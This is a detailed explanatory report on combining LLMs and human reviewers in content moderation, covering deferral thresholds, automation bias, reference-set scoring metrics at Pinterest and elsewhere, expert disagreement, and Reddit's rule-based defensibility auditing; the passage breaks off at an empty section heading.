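Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Lykouris and Weng object to fixed thresholds because the numbers of posts and available reviewers keep changing. When the queue is long, each additional post delays the others, which raises the cost of a review. If the cost in the opening example rose from 1 to 2, only posts between 20% and 60% would be worth reviewing. Their algorithm sends a post to people only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the model outweighs the cost of the delay.

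In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to LLMs, with a threshold that changes with the backlog. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions, not moderation, and assumed that the experts were always right.

Both studies also address the weakness of active learning, which is that nobody checks the posts on which the model is confidently wrong. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so it sends unfamiliar types of question to experts until there is enough evidence to trust the model. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions.

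The order of the queue matters too, because a violating post does more harm if more people see it while it waits for review. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated a queue sorted by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. They used 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers had labelled the tweets, and about 0.29% were hateful. No model they tested could find most of the hate without also flagging a lot of permitted speech. GPT-5.1, for example, had high recall but very low precision.

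The models were much better at ranking. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half the hateful ones. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was therefore hateful, so reviewing the whole group would make sense only if catching one hateful tweet justified at least 22 reviews. In the simulation, as many moderators as Twitter reported having could prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, assuming a wage of $20 an hour.

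### Two designs at Google

Google Ads uses an LLM as the expensive reviewer and cheaper methods to decide what it sees. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe the process for a policy on sexual content in image ads:

1. Cheaper methods pick out images that resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations or get high scores from older models.
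2. Software discards duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have labels, and then selects a varied sample.
3. The LLM labels the sample, using a prompt that policy experts wrote and further training refined.
4. The system copies each label to images that are nearly identical.
5. The newly labelled images help to find candidates for the next round.

The LLM reviewed only about 400,000 of the 400 million images collected over 30 days. Copying the labels doubled the number of ads marked as violating. The whole process labelled roughly twice as many images as an older model, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy. Qiao and colleagues give no error rate for the copied labels, which matters because one wrong label can spread to many ads.

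The funnel also has trouble finding new kinds of violations, which may neither resemble anything in the collection nor come from a suspicious account. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up system that compares images with written descriptions of violations, so it doesn't need example images to start from.

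The other Google design helps human raters directly. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced, on a queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. Raters found about 90% of the reports to be wrong, so the model's first use was to discard reports that clearly needed no review. GPT-3.5 would have been a poor choice for this, since in *LLM-Mod* (2024) it caught only 43.1% of rule-breaking Reddit posts.

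Thomas and colleagues ran PaLM 2 on 2,700 reported items without letting it affect any decisions. They estimated that it could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations in it. By those figures, only about 1.2% of the discarded items would have been violations, far below the 10% threshold in the opening example. But the model would have discarded only about 46% of the permitted items, compared with 85% to 99% in earlier tests on individual policies. The live prompt had to cover every policy at once in simplified wording, which probably explains some of the difference.

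In a second trial, raters saw highlights on words that the LLM had selected as relevant. Their precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in speed. These are large gains, but the raters had volunteered, and Thomas and colleagues compared two weeks with the highlights to the two weeks before. Some of the improvement could have come from easier content or from raters knowing they were in a trial.

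The model can also check people's work by sending a post to more raters when it disagrees with the first one. PaLM 2 disagreed with 7.4% of 80,000 human decisions. When researchers examined 100 disagreements about hate speech, they sided with the model in 49 and with the original rater in 43, and lacked the context to decide the other 8. For violent extremism, they sided with the model in 34 and the rater in 50. The researchers were not trained raters, but the results suggest that disagreement is a good way to find decisions worth reviewing.

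### Following the model's suggestion

A reviewer who sees the model's answer may stop checking it properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest of these experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures, presumably to avoid the extra work. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A moderation tool creates the same incentive if it demands a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the model, although the experiment did not involve moderation. Requiring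 a reason for agreeing as well as for overruling would remove that incentive.

Suggestions don't necessarily save time either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. On the main collection, people took 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People who got suggestions felt more confident and often adopted them, which significantly changed the labels. The LLMs scored higher when tested against those labels, so labels made with a model's help are a poor test of that model.

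Google's video raters seem to have been more careful. Deodhar and colleagues gave them hints that marked possible violations on a video's timeline. The raters accepted 35% of the hints, although the researchers had set the system so that at least 40% should be right, which suggests that the raters did not accept them blindly. An earlier version of the hints cut review time by 14% for violating videos longer than ten minutes and by 20% for those longer than half an hour. Raters may still miss violations that the model did not mark, and Deodhar and colleagues list automation bias as a risk.

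Good suggestions can also reduce people's biases. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses. People tended to favour the business, for instance when it cited rules or offered compensation. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI weakened most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had written the suggestions from the decisions of real moderators, so the experiment shows the effect of good advice but doesn't test how a model's mistakes would affect people.

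Reviewers' over-reliance on the model changes the calculation behind the thresholds. Suppose reviewers working alone are wrong on 10% of the posts in a queue and the model is wrong on 30%. If reviewers accept the model's answer without checking on three posts in ten, their error rate rises to 16%. A platform can measure over-reliance by planting some wrong suggestions among the real ones and counting how many of them reviewers accept. It can also ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the model's.

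### Hard cases and appeals

Good routing sends the obvious posts to the model and leaves reviewers with the harder ones. This may spare reviewers some of the worst material. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) cites research linking frequent exposure to toxic content and large workloads to burnout, stress and secondary trauma, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that LLMs could handle the most egregious content. Reviewers may also concentrate better with fewer harmless posts to get through. But a queue of only borderline posts gives them few easy decisions, and they will probably be less accurate on it than on a normal mix. Productivity targets based on the old mix would leave them too little time per post.

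One remedy is to assign more people to harder posts. *Venire* (2024), a system for volunteer-run communities, uses past decisions to predict where moderators would disagree and sends those cases to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases said it helped them resolve difficult ones with more confidence. A panel requires several reviews, so it makes sense only where a single reviewer is likely to be wrong.

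Appeals change the best threshold for automatic removal. If quick and accurate appeals reduced the average cost of a wrongful removal from 5 to 3, the platform could remove posts automatically above 67% instead of 80%, ignoring the cost of the appeals. More people would then have to appeal to get permitted posts back, and the saving disappears if they don't appeal or if the second decision repeats the first. Thomas and colleagues say that an appeal against an LLM's decision should not go back to the same LLM. A human reviewer who can see the original decision may also follow it too readily, so hiding it would make the appeal a better check. An independent second decision matters even more if the platform uses appeal outcomes as training data.

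Appeals by authors also correct only mistaken removals, because someone whose violating post stays up has no reason to appeal. For those posts, the platform depends on reports from other users, and most of the reports in Google's queue were wrong.

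## Scoring decisions against an expert reference set

To set thresholds well, a platform has to know how often its models and reviewers are wrong. Error rates estimated from appeals are skewed, so platforms have models and reviewers label the same reference set, for which experts have already decided the correct labels.

Tian and colleagues described Pinterest's reference set in February 2026. Each label is tied to a particular version of the policy. Pinterest never alters a version of the set after releasing it, so it can compare two vendors, or two prompts for the same LLM, on the same test months apart. The set is small because Pinterest spends the money on reliable labels and a wide range of content, including edge cases.

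### Misread rules and unclear rules

Pinterest measures whether labellers match the reference set (correctness) and whether they match each other (consistency, using kappa). Suppose two reviewers each label 80 of 100 items correctly. They agree on all 100 items if they get the same 20 wrong, but on only 60 if their errors don't overlap. Correctness is the same in both cases, but the errors probably have different causes.

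Tian and colleagues treat high consistency with low correctness as a sign of a shared misreading of the rule, which calls for retraining on it. Low consistency points to unclear wording or poor training.

The first diagnosis assumes that the experts are reading the policy text correctly. Pinterest wants its reference labels to reflect the intent of the written policy, which the experts know better than anyone. If every reviewer reads a sentence one way and the experts read it another, its wording may not match what the experts meant, and rewriting it would be better than retraining reviewers to ignore the wording. A related problem is that the policy may not lead to a single decision. *RuleSafe-VL*, a 2026 test of moderation by models that read images and text, has the label "underdetermined" for such cases. Without that label, experts have to pick one decision, and the test penalises anyone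 who picked another.

### Adding unfamiliar content

A reference set can only reveal mistakes on the kinds of content it contains. To check how varied its reference set is, Pinterest uses a model that converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then sorts the embeddings into 256 broad groups.

coverage = number of groups with at least one item in the set ÷ 256

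A set with items from 192 groups has a coverage of 75%. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the mix of content in the set with the mix on the live platform. For each group, let s be its share of the set, t its share of live traffic, and a the average of s and t.

divergence = ½ × sum of s × log₂(s ÷ a) + ½ × sum of t × log₂(t ÷ a)

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no groups in common. For example, if there are only two groups, split 50–50 in the set and 90–10 in traffic, the result is about 0.15. Pinterest does not aim for 0, because a set that matched traffic would contain hardly any violations.

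To extend the set, Pinterest collects candidates from user reports and from the samples it uses to measure prevalence. A model uses each candidate's embedding to estimate how likely the item would be to already be in the set. Specialists then label mainly the items with low estimates, so they spend their time on content unlike what they have already labelled.

Coverage is a fairly weak guarantee, though, because one item is enough to cover a group, and the groups are based on how images look rather than which rules apply to them. A nudity rule can prohibit one photograph and allow a nearly identical one because of an exception for art or medicine. A platform should also count how many items test each rule and each exception.

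### Pinterest's comparison of people and models

Pinterest tested its labellers on a reference set of adult content. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, from one trained reviewer who was not a specialist. The "balanced" prompts aimed for good all-round performance, and another aimed to minimise false positives.

| Labeller | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
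| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +3.4 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −3.2 | −0.5 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +0.9 | +3.1 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, minimum false positives | −5.8 | −6.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −6.9 | −0.5 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the LLMs performed about as well as a single reviewer. That is fair judged by F1, but the last column shows that the models with balanced prompts wrongly flagged far more permitted content.

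Pinterest did not publish the reviewer's own scores, but it is possible to work them out approximately. The published differences fit together only if about 58% of the items were violations and the reviewer had a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 13%. For every 1,000 items, that gives roughly the following results:

| Labeller | Caught, of 580 violations | Wrongly flagged, of 420 permitted items | F1 |
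|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 435 | 55 | 0.81 |
| Majority of three reviewers | 460 | 45 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | 485 | 140 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, balanced | 515 | 125 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | 565 | 255 | 0.81 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about six in ten permitted items, yet its F1 was almost the same as the reviewer's. The reason is clear when F1 is written in terms of counts:

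F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

Permitted items that a labeller correctly leaves alone do not count towards F1. When most items are violations, a labeller can make up for many false alarms by catching a few more violations. A system that flagged everything in this set would have an F1 of 0.73.

Pinterest also reports informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate, so a system that flags everything scores 0. By this measure, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt scored 3.0 points below the reviewer, GPT-4.1 11.0 points below and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25.3 points below. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes another option, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses the counts of true and false positives and true and false negatives.

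No single score can show which labeller is best, because that depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common violations are. If a missed violation counts for 10 penalty points and a wrongful removal for 5, the reviewer's mistakes on 1,000 items total 1,725 points and GPT-5's total about 1,275, so GPT-5 is the better choice for this set. But if only 1% of the items were violations and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5's total would be more than twice the reviewer's.

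Newer models have narrowed the gap in false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports later Pinterest tests of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which have since been replaced. In two unnamed policy areas, their false positive rates ranged from 2.7 points below a single reviewer's to 3.7 points above. Gemini 3.1 Pro's informedness was 0.7 points higher than the reviewer's in one area and 4.5 points higher in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer false positives than the reviewer in one area, but its recall there was 14 points lower. A majority vote of three LLM answers came within 1.8 points of the reviewer's F1 in one area and 0.6 in the other, though three human reviewers still did better.

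These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The policy areas may differ, and in one of them specialists had rechecked the reference labels and engineers had tuned the prompts to reduce false positives. Neither Pinterest study gives the size of its reference sets or any margin of error. With 420 permitted items, chance alone could move the reviewer's false positive rate by about 3 points in either direction, so the large gaps in the first study are probably real, but some of the small gaps in the second may be due to chance.

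Pinterest's engineers also use the reference set to develop prompts, changing the wording and checking the score until it is good enough. As with OpenAI's loop for revising a policy, the final score then overstates the prompt's accuracy. If 20 equally good prompts were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 82% on 1,000 items by luck. The reported score should therefore come from items that the engineers did not use to develop the prompt.

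Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a similar precaution for evaluating AI models' answers about the news. Each round, they aim to keep 65% of their test questions, so that they can compare results over time, and to replace the rest. They also keep the questions secret so that AI companies can't tune their models to them.

### Why the error rates do not carry over to live traffic

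A labeller's false positive rate is an average over different kinds of permitted content, and edge cases are much easier to get wrong than obviously harmless posts such as holiday photographs. Gemini 3.5's false positive rate on Bluesky posts was about 1.5% in the random sample but about two thirds among posts that Bluesky had labelled. Majumdar and colleagues also tested the model on two other collections. It flagged none of the posts from verified organisations in one, and roughly 11% of the permitted posts that closely resembled moderated ones in the other.

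Scoring against the reference set can rank two models in the wrong order. This could happen if model A wrongly flags 30% of borderline permitted posts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, while model B wrongly flags 20% and 1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set, 90% of permitted items borderline | 27% | 18% |
| Live traffic, 1% of permitted posts borderline | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Model B looks clearly better on the reference set but would make three times as many false alarms on the platform. This happens because the set is filled with edge cases, which are still the best way to test whether a labeller understands the policy.

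Dobi and colleagues estimate error rates on items drawn from live traffic by the same random method that Pinterest uses to measure prevalence. A simple random sample works well for estimating the false positive rate, because nearly all of it is permitted content. To estimate recall, a platform also has to sample more heavily from posts that are likely to violate the policy and correct for the oversampling in the calculation.

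### Professional moderators and multimodal models

The Pinterest studies report quality in relative terms and give little information about each model's cost. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) gives absolute figures for both. The researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable content. They collected 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and professional reviewers judged up to the first minute of each. The set had 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers have to avoid.

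The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and software put the video in the category if any answer was yes. All of these models have since been replaced.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
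| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human review cost about 65 cents per video, and Flash-Lite cost less than 2 cents. Paying more for a model did not improve results, since GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and had a slightly lower F1. GPT-4o did particularly badly on death, injury and conflict, where it caught only 64% of the relevant videos.

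F1 again makes the difference in false alarms look small. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the unproblematic videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. Individual words caused some of Gemini's mistakes. It mistook a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", for one about drugs, and every model made the same mistake with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction.

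However, the human score is probably too high. The labels were the reviewers' own decisions, and a senior colleague, who may have been inclined to accept them, checked a sample. The models also lost points whenever they disagreed with a reviewer's uncorrected mistake. In one case the senior colleague caught, every model had correctly put a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter in the death and injury category, but the reviewer had not. The comparison would have been fairer if a second group of reviewers had labelled the videos without seeing the first group's answers.

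Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter, with people checking what it flags. In this collection, Flash-Lite flagged about 60% of the videos. Reviewing only those would have reduced the total cost from $974 to about $610, but would have missed the 5% of relevant videos that the model didn't flag. The saving is modest because 55% of the videos belonged in the category being tested. It would be much greater on ordinary traffic, where a model should flag far fewer items.

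### When the experts disagree

All these scores are calculated as if the reference label were correct, but experts do not always agree on the label. Goldfarb and colleagues had subject-matter experts judge news answers using detailed shared standards. The experts' agreement was between 0.69 and 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. A senior expert settles most disagreements, and if experts repeatedly disagree over the same standard, its wording is revised. Where experts differ for good reasons, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The resulting label can be used for scoring, but the experts who disagreed with it are not necessarily wrong.

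Leaving out the disputed items would make the scores cleaner but less useful, because it can hide differences between models. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) had people answer five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed around a German state election. The labellers largely agreed on whether a post was political (alpha of 0.81) but not on whether it was intolerant (0.48), which is much closer to what a moderator has to decide. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model both had an F1 of 0.95 on the political question. On intolerance, the researchers compared the models' answers with the spread of human opinion, and the larger model's error was nearly twice the smaller one's (0.31 and 0.17).

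Disagreement also limits how well any model can do. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the jury study, estimated this limit. They wanted to separate real differences of opinion from carelessness and changes of mind, so they looked at how often people gave a different answer when they saw the same item again. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, two answers will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), which gives:

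p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

For one group of disputed comments, r was 0.291, so p was about 0.18. The next step removes this noise from the votes:

share who really hold a view = (observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

Gordon and colleagues estimated that if six of ten people call such a comment toxic, about 65% really think so. They then scored a model's single decision against each person's usual answer instead of the majority's.

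They applied this to a large collection of comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model popular at the time scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against individuals' usual answers. A hypothetical model that always predicted the majority's answer would also have scored only 0.73 against individuals' usual answers, with a recall of 49%. In identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task on which people rarely disagree, such a model was 99.7% accurate.

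Because the method first removes inconsistency within each person's own answers, the fall comes from disagreement between people. Without that step, the imaginary model would have scored 0.70. The true limit may be somewhat higher than 0.73, since another way of estimating p gave 0.81. In a check on comments that people had rated at least three times, the correction closed only about a third of the gap between the raw score and the score against people's most frequent answers.

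The limit should also be higher for reviewers who follow a detailed policy, but even experts disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which the expert moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

A platform can measure the limit of its own test by giving it to experts who did not help settle the reference labels, as *RuleSafe-VL* does. If those experts match the labels 90% of the time, a model that scores 93% does not necessarily understand the policy better than they do. It may have learned the preferences of the experts who settled the disputes, especially if their decisions also shaped its prompt or training.

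## When agreeing with moderators and following the policy come apart

Experts sometimes disagree about a label because the rule supports more than one answer. r/AskReddit, a Reddit community where people post questions for other users to answer, has a rule titled "No questions seeking professional advice". Suppose somebody asks nurses which symptoms people most often ignore. A moderator could remove the question because the answers would amount to medical advice, or approve it because the person isn't asking about a problem of their own. If the moderator removes it and a model approves it, a test against moderators' decisions counts the approval as a mistake, even though the rule allows it.

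A model can also agree with a moderator who misapplied the policy. Meta's rules prohibited praise for dangerous organisations but allowed people to report on them. When two reviewers removed a news report as praise, the Oversight Board found that the allowance for reporting covered the post, so a model that removed it would have agreed with both reviewers but misapplied the policy. The Board thought the reviewers' mistake was understandable because Meta defined praise so broadly.

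O'Herlihy and Català (2026), two researchers at Reddit, call this problem the agreement trap in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*. They propose checking whether the rules support a decision, instead of whether a moderator made the same one. In April 2026 they reported testing this on more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made about Reddit content, none of which affected live posts.

### Auditing decisions against the rules

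In Reddit's test, an LLM audited each decision. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from a generation that Google has since replaced. It worked in a fixed order:

1. It received the content, Reddit's platform-wide rules, the community's own rules, past decisions, and the decision to check.
2. It wrote out a chain of reasoning from the rules to that decision and cited the rule it relied on.
3. It rated the weight of precedent as high, medium or low.
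4. It recorded whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.
5. It gave the decision one of three levels.

The auditor had to cite a rule before it chose a level, which makes it harder to pick a verdict first and justify it afterwards. These are the levels:

- robustly defensible: an explicit rule clearly authorises the decision
- plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous about such a case but could reasonably support the decision
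- indefensible: no rule authorises the decision, the content complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that the rules don't contain

Two indices summarise the results:

defensibility index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions ÷ all audited decisions

ambiguity index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support ÷ all audited decisions

O'Herlihy and Català report both for a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, and for a "balanced" sample of 19,899 decisions that deliberately included more contested cases.

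| Measure | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Defensible share of false negatives | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Agreed with the moderator but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

A false negative here is content that a moderator removed and the model approved. By the auditor's count, the rules supported the model's approval in about four out of five of these cases. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that agreement scores mostly penalise models for following the policy.

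They also tested whether clearer rules reduce ambiguity. The moderators of r/AskReddit have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them at three levels of detail. The auditor judged the same 37,286 decisions under each version.

| Rule text | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Headings, descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
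| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Most of the improvement came from adding short descriptions to the rule headings. Removals benefited most, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. With headings alone, the rules could also have supported approval for 32.0% of the removals. That share fell to 10.2% with either of the longer versions.

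This is the study's most useful result for policy writers, because the decisions and the auditor stayed the same and only the rule text changed. O'Herlihy and Català say that vague rules make decisions ambiguous, not indefensible, but the number of indefensible decisions also fell by a quarter with the longer rules. The experiment did not include rules padded to the same length without new information, so some of the drop in ambiguity could come from giving the auditor more text to cite.

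### What the gap between the scores measures

O'Herlihy and Català report a difference of 33 to 46.6 percentage points between F1 and the defensibility index, and call it the penalty of the agreement trap. But the two scores measure different things, because F1 ignores content that both the moderator and the model approve, while the defensibility index counts it.

Suppose moderators remove 100 of 1,000 posts, and a model removes 50 of those and 50 others. Its F1 is 0.50. Suppose also that the rules are perfectly clear and the moderators are always right, so all 100 disagreements are the model's mistakes. The model's other 900 decisions are defensible, which makes its defensibility index 90%. The two scores differ by 40 points even though F1 counted no valid decision as an error.

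Plain agreement is a fairer comparison with the defensibility index. The model and the moderators agreed on 66% of the 19,899 decisions in the balanced sample, disagreeing on 6,760, which puts agreement 21 points below the index rather than 33. The number of defensible disagreements is better evidence for the trap than either gap, but it depends entirely on trusting the auditor.

The published counts also make it possible to compare decisions where the model and the moderator agreed with decisions where they didn't.

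| Balanced sample | Decisions | Indefensible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and moderator agreed | 13,139 | about 1,200 | about 9% |
| Model and moderator disagreed | 6,760 | 1,311 | 19% |

A decision is roughly half as likely to be indefensible when the model and the moderator agree. But they agreed on nearly half of the indefensible decisions, so a platform that examined only disagreements would miss those.

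A high defensibility index can also be easy to reach. When violations are rare, a model that approves everything will score well on it, as it would on plain accuracy. Vague rules make a high score easier still. Almost any heated comment could be removed or kept under a rule worded only as "be civil", so a model could decide such cases at random and its decisions would still be defensible.

The ambiguity index should expose vague rules of this kind, but the auditor also marked 86% to 90% of the indefensible decisions as ambiguous. If ambiguity means that the rules support both decisions, a decision the rules don't support shouldn't count as ambiguous. This probably happens because the check tests only whether the rules support the opposite decision. When a model wrongly approves a clear violation, the rules do support removing it, so the index counts the model's mistake as a fault in the rules.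 Judging by the published rates for the random sample, indefensible decisions make up roughly three in ten of those the auditor called ambiguous.

### A gate for automation

O'Herlihy and Català propose using the two indices to decide where a model may act alone. Under their Governance Gate, a community qualifies if it has at least 25 audited decisions, a defensibility index of at least 90% and an ambiguity index of at most 15%. People would review the decisions in every other community.

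The researchers sorted the 270 communities with enough decisions into three groups. In 165 communities, the model's decisions were nearly all defensible and few were ambiguous. In another 65, an average of 92.2% were defensible but 23.0% were ambiguous, so clearer rules would probably help more than a better model. In the remaining 40, only 67.7% were defensible. An agreement score would not distinguish the ambiguous decisions in the second group from the indefensible ones in the third.

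The gate would automate 78.6% of decisions. According to the study, it would reduce the share of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72%, which the authors call a 64.9% reduction in risk. However, a fall from 5.66% to 2.72% is a reduction of 52%. The study's table of four possible gates suggests where the larger figure comes from, because every reduction in it fits the same formula:

reduction = 1 − (coverage × indefensible rate among automated decisions) ÷ 6.08%

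Coverage is the share of decisions that pass the gate, and 6.08% appears to be the indefensible rate with no gate. For the recommended gate, the formula gives 1 − (0.774 × 2.76%) ÷ 6.08%, or 64.9%. The formula treats every decision that the gate sends to a person as free of risk, so a gate that automated nothing would count as reducing risk by 100%.

The gate seems to identify the communities where the model does badly. The same figures imply that about 17% of the model's decisions in the excluded communities were indefensible, compared with under 3% in those that passed. But the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same decisions, which tends to overstate how well the gate works. Also, with only 25 decisions, a community where 15% of the model's decisions are indefensible would still have about a one in four chance of meeting the defensibility threshold. Only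 270 of the 4,565 communities in the sample had at least 25.

### Whether the auditor can be trusted

All these figures depend on how one model interprets the rules. If that model is lenient, the defensibility index will be too high everywhere. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge the risk of circularity and offer four replies.

They argue that an auditor that merely preferred the moderating model's decisions would have given them a low defensibility index, whereas theirs found most of them defensible. This seems backwards, because an auditor biased towards the model would find its decisions defensible more often, as this one did. The risk of bias is real, because the study's appendix describes a calibration on the balanced sample in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the moderator and the auditor.

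The study's best evidence is a survey in which 121 respondents rated how defensible 30 decisions were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's, but with only 30 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation also shows only that the respondents and the auditor put the cases in a similar order. It would be just as high if the auditor were too generous to every decision by the same amount. The study does not describe the respondents as policy experts.

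The r/AskReddit experiment is another reply to the objection that the indices merely reflect the auditor's preferences. If they did, they should not have changed with the rule text. This argument is good for the ambiguity index, which fell by more than half, but weaker for the defensibility index, which hardly changed.

The last reply is that the cases the auditor called ambiguous also got less stable scores when it judged them repeatedly. This shows that the auditor is consistent with itself, but both measurements come from the same model. In these repeated runs, the researchers audited 100 contested cases 1,000 times each. Even with very little randomness in the model's output, 44 of the cases got an "indefensible" verdict in between 10% and 90% of the runs, so a single audit is not enough for cases like these.

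A platform could leave more of the judgement to people by asking its reviewers a different question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares asking people for one answer with asking them for every answer they consider reasonable. If ten reviewers all think a rule allows either decision, seven might still choose removal when they have to pick one. The label then makes removal look like a fairly clear choice, although nobody thought keeping the item was wrong. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic text, and the judge that looked best under the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. For moderation, policy experts could mark each item in the reference set "remove", "keep" or "either", and a model would lose points only for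 choosing an answer they had ruled out.

### Why rules leave room for judgement

Better auditing would show whether a decision follows the policy's text, but we would still have to decide whether following the text is enough. Legal philosophers have discussed this question for decades, and O'Herlihy and Català borrow from one of them, H. L. A. Hart, who wrote *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart held that language has an "open texture". As *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains, a rule's words have a settled core of meaning and a penumbra where people dispute how they apply. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers an electric wheelchair. Adding definitions helps only up to a point, because the words in them have penumbras too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds Hart's argument that judges need some discretion because lawmakers cannot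 specify in advance what to do in every situation.

Even in the penumbra, past decisions can make one choice better than another, because in Hart's system they indicate how to resolve later disputes about the same issue. The first moderator to see the question for nurses could reasonably decide either way. If moderators have since removed 50 questions like it, approving the next one still fits the rule's heading but treats the person who asked it differently from the other 50. Reddit's auditor receives past decisions for this reason, though its consistency depends on how closely it follows them.

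A platform can check how a decision was reached even when more than one outcome is defensible. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on AI for legal work, suggests that software could verify whether an argument addresses every required factor in the right order, without determining the conclusion. A platform could similarly require a moderation model to address each exception to a rule before recommending removal.

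### When clear words give the wrong result

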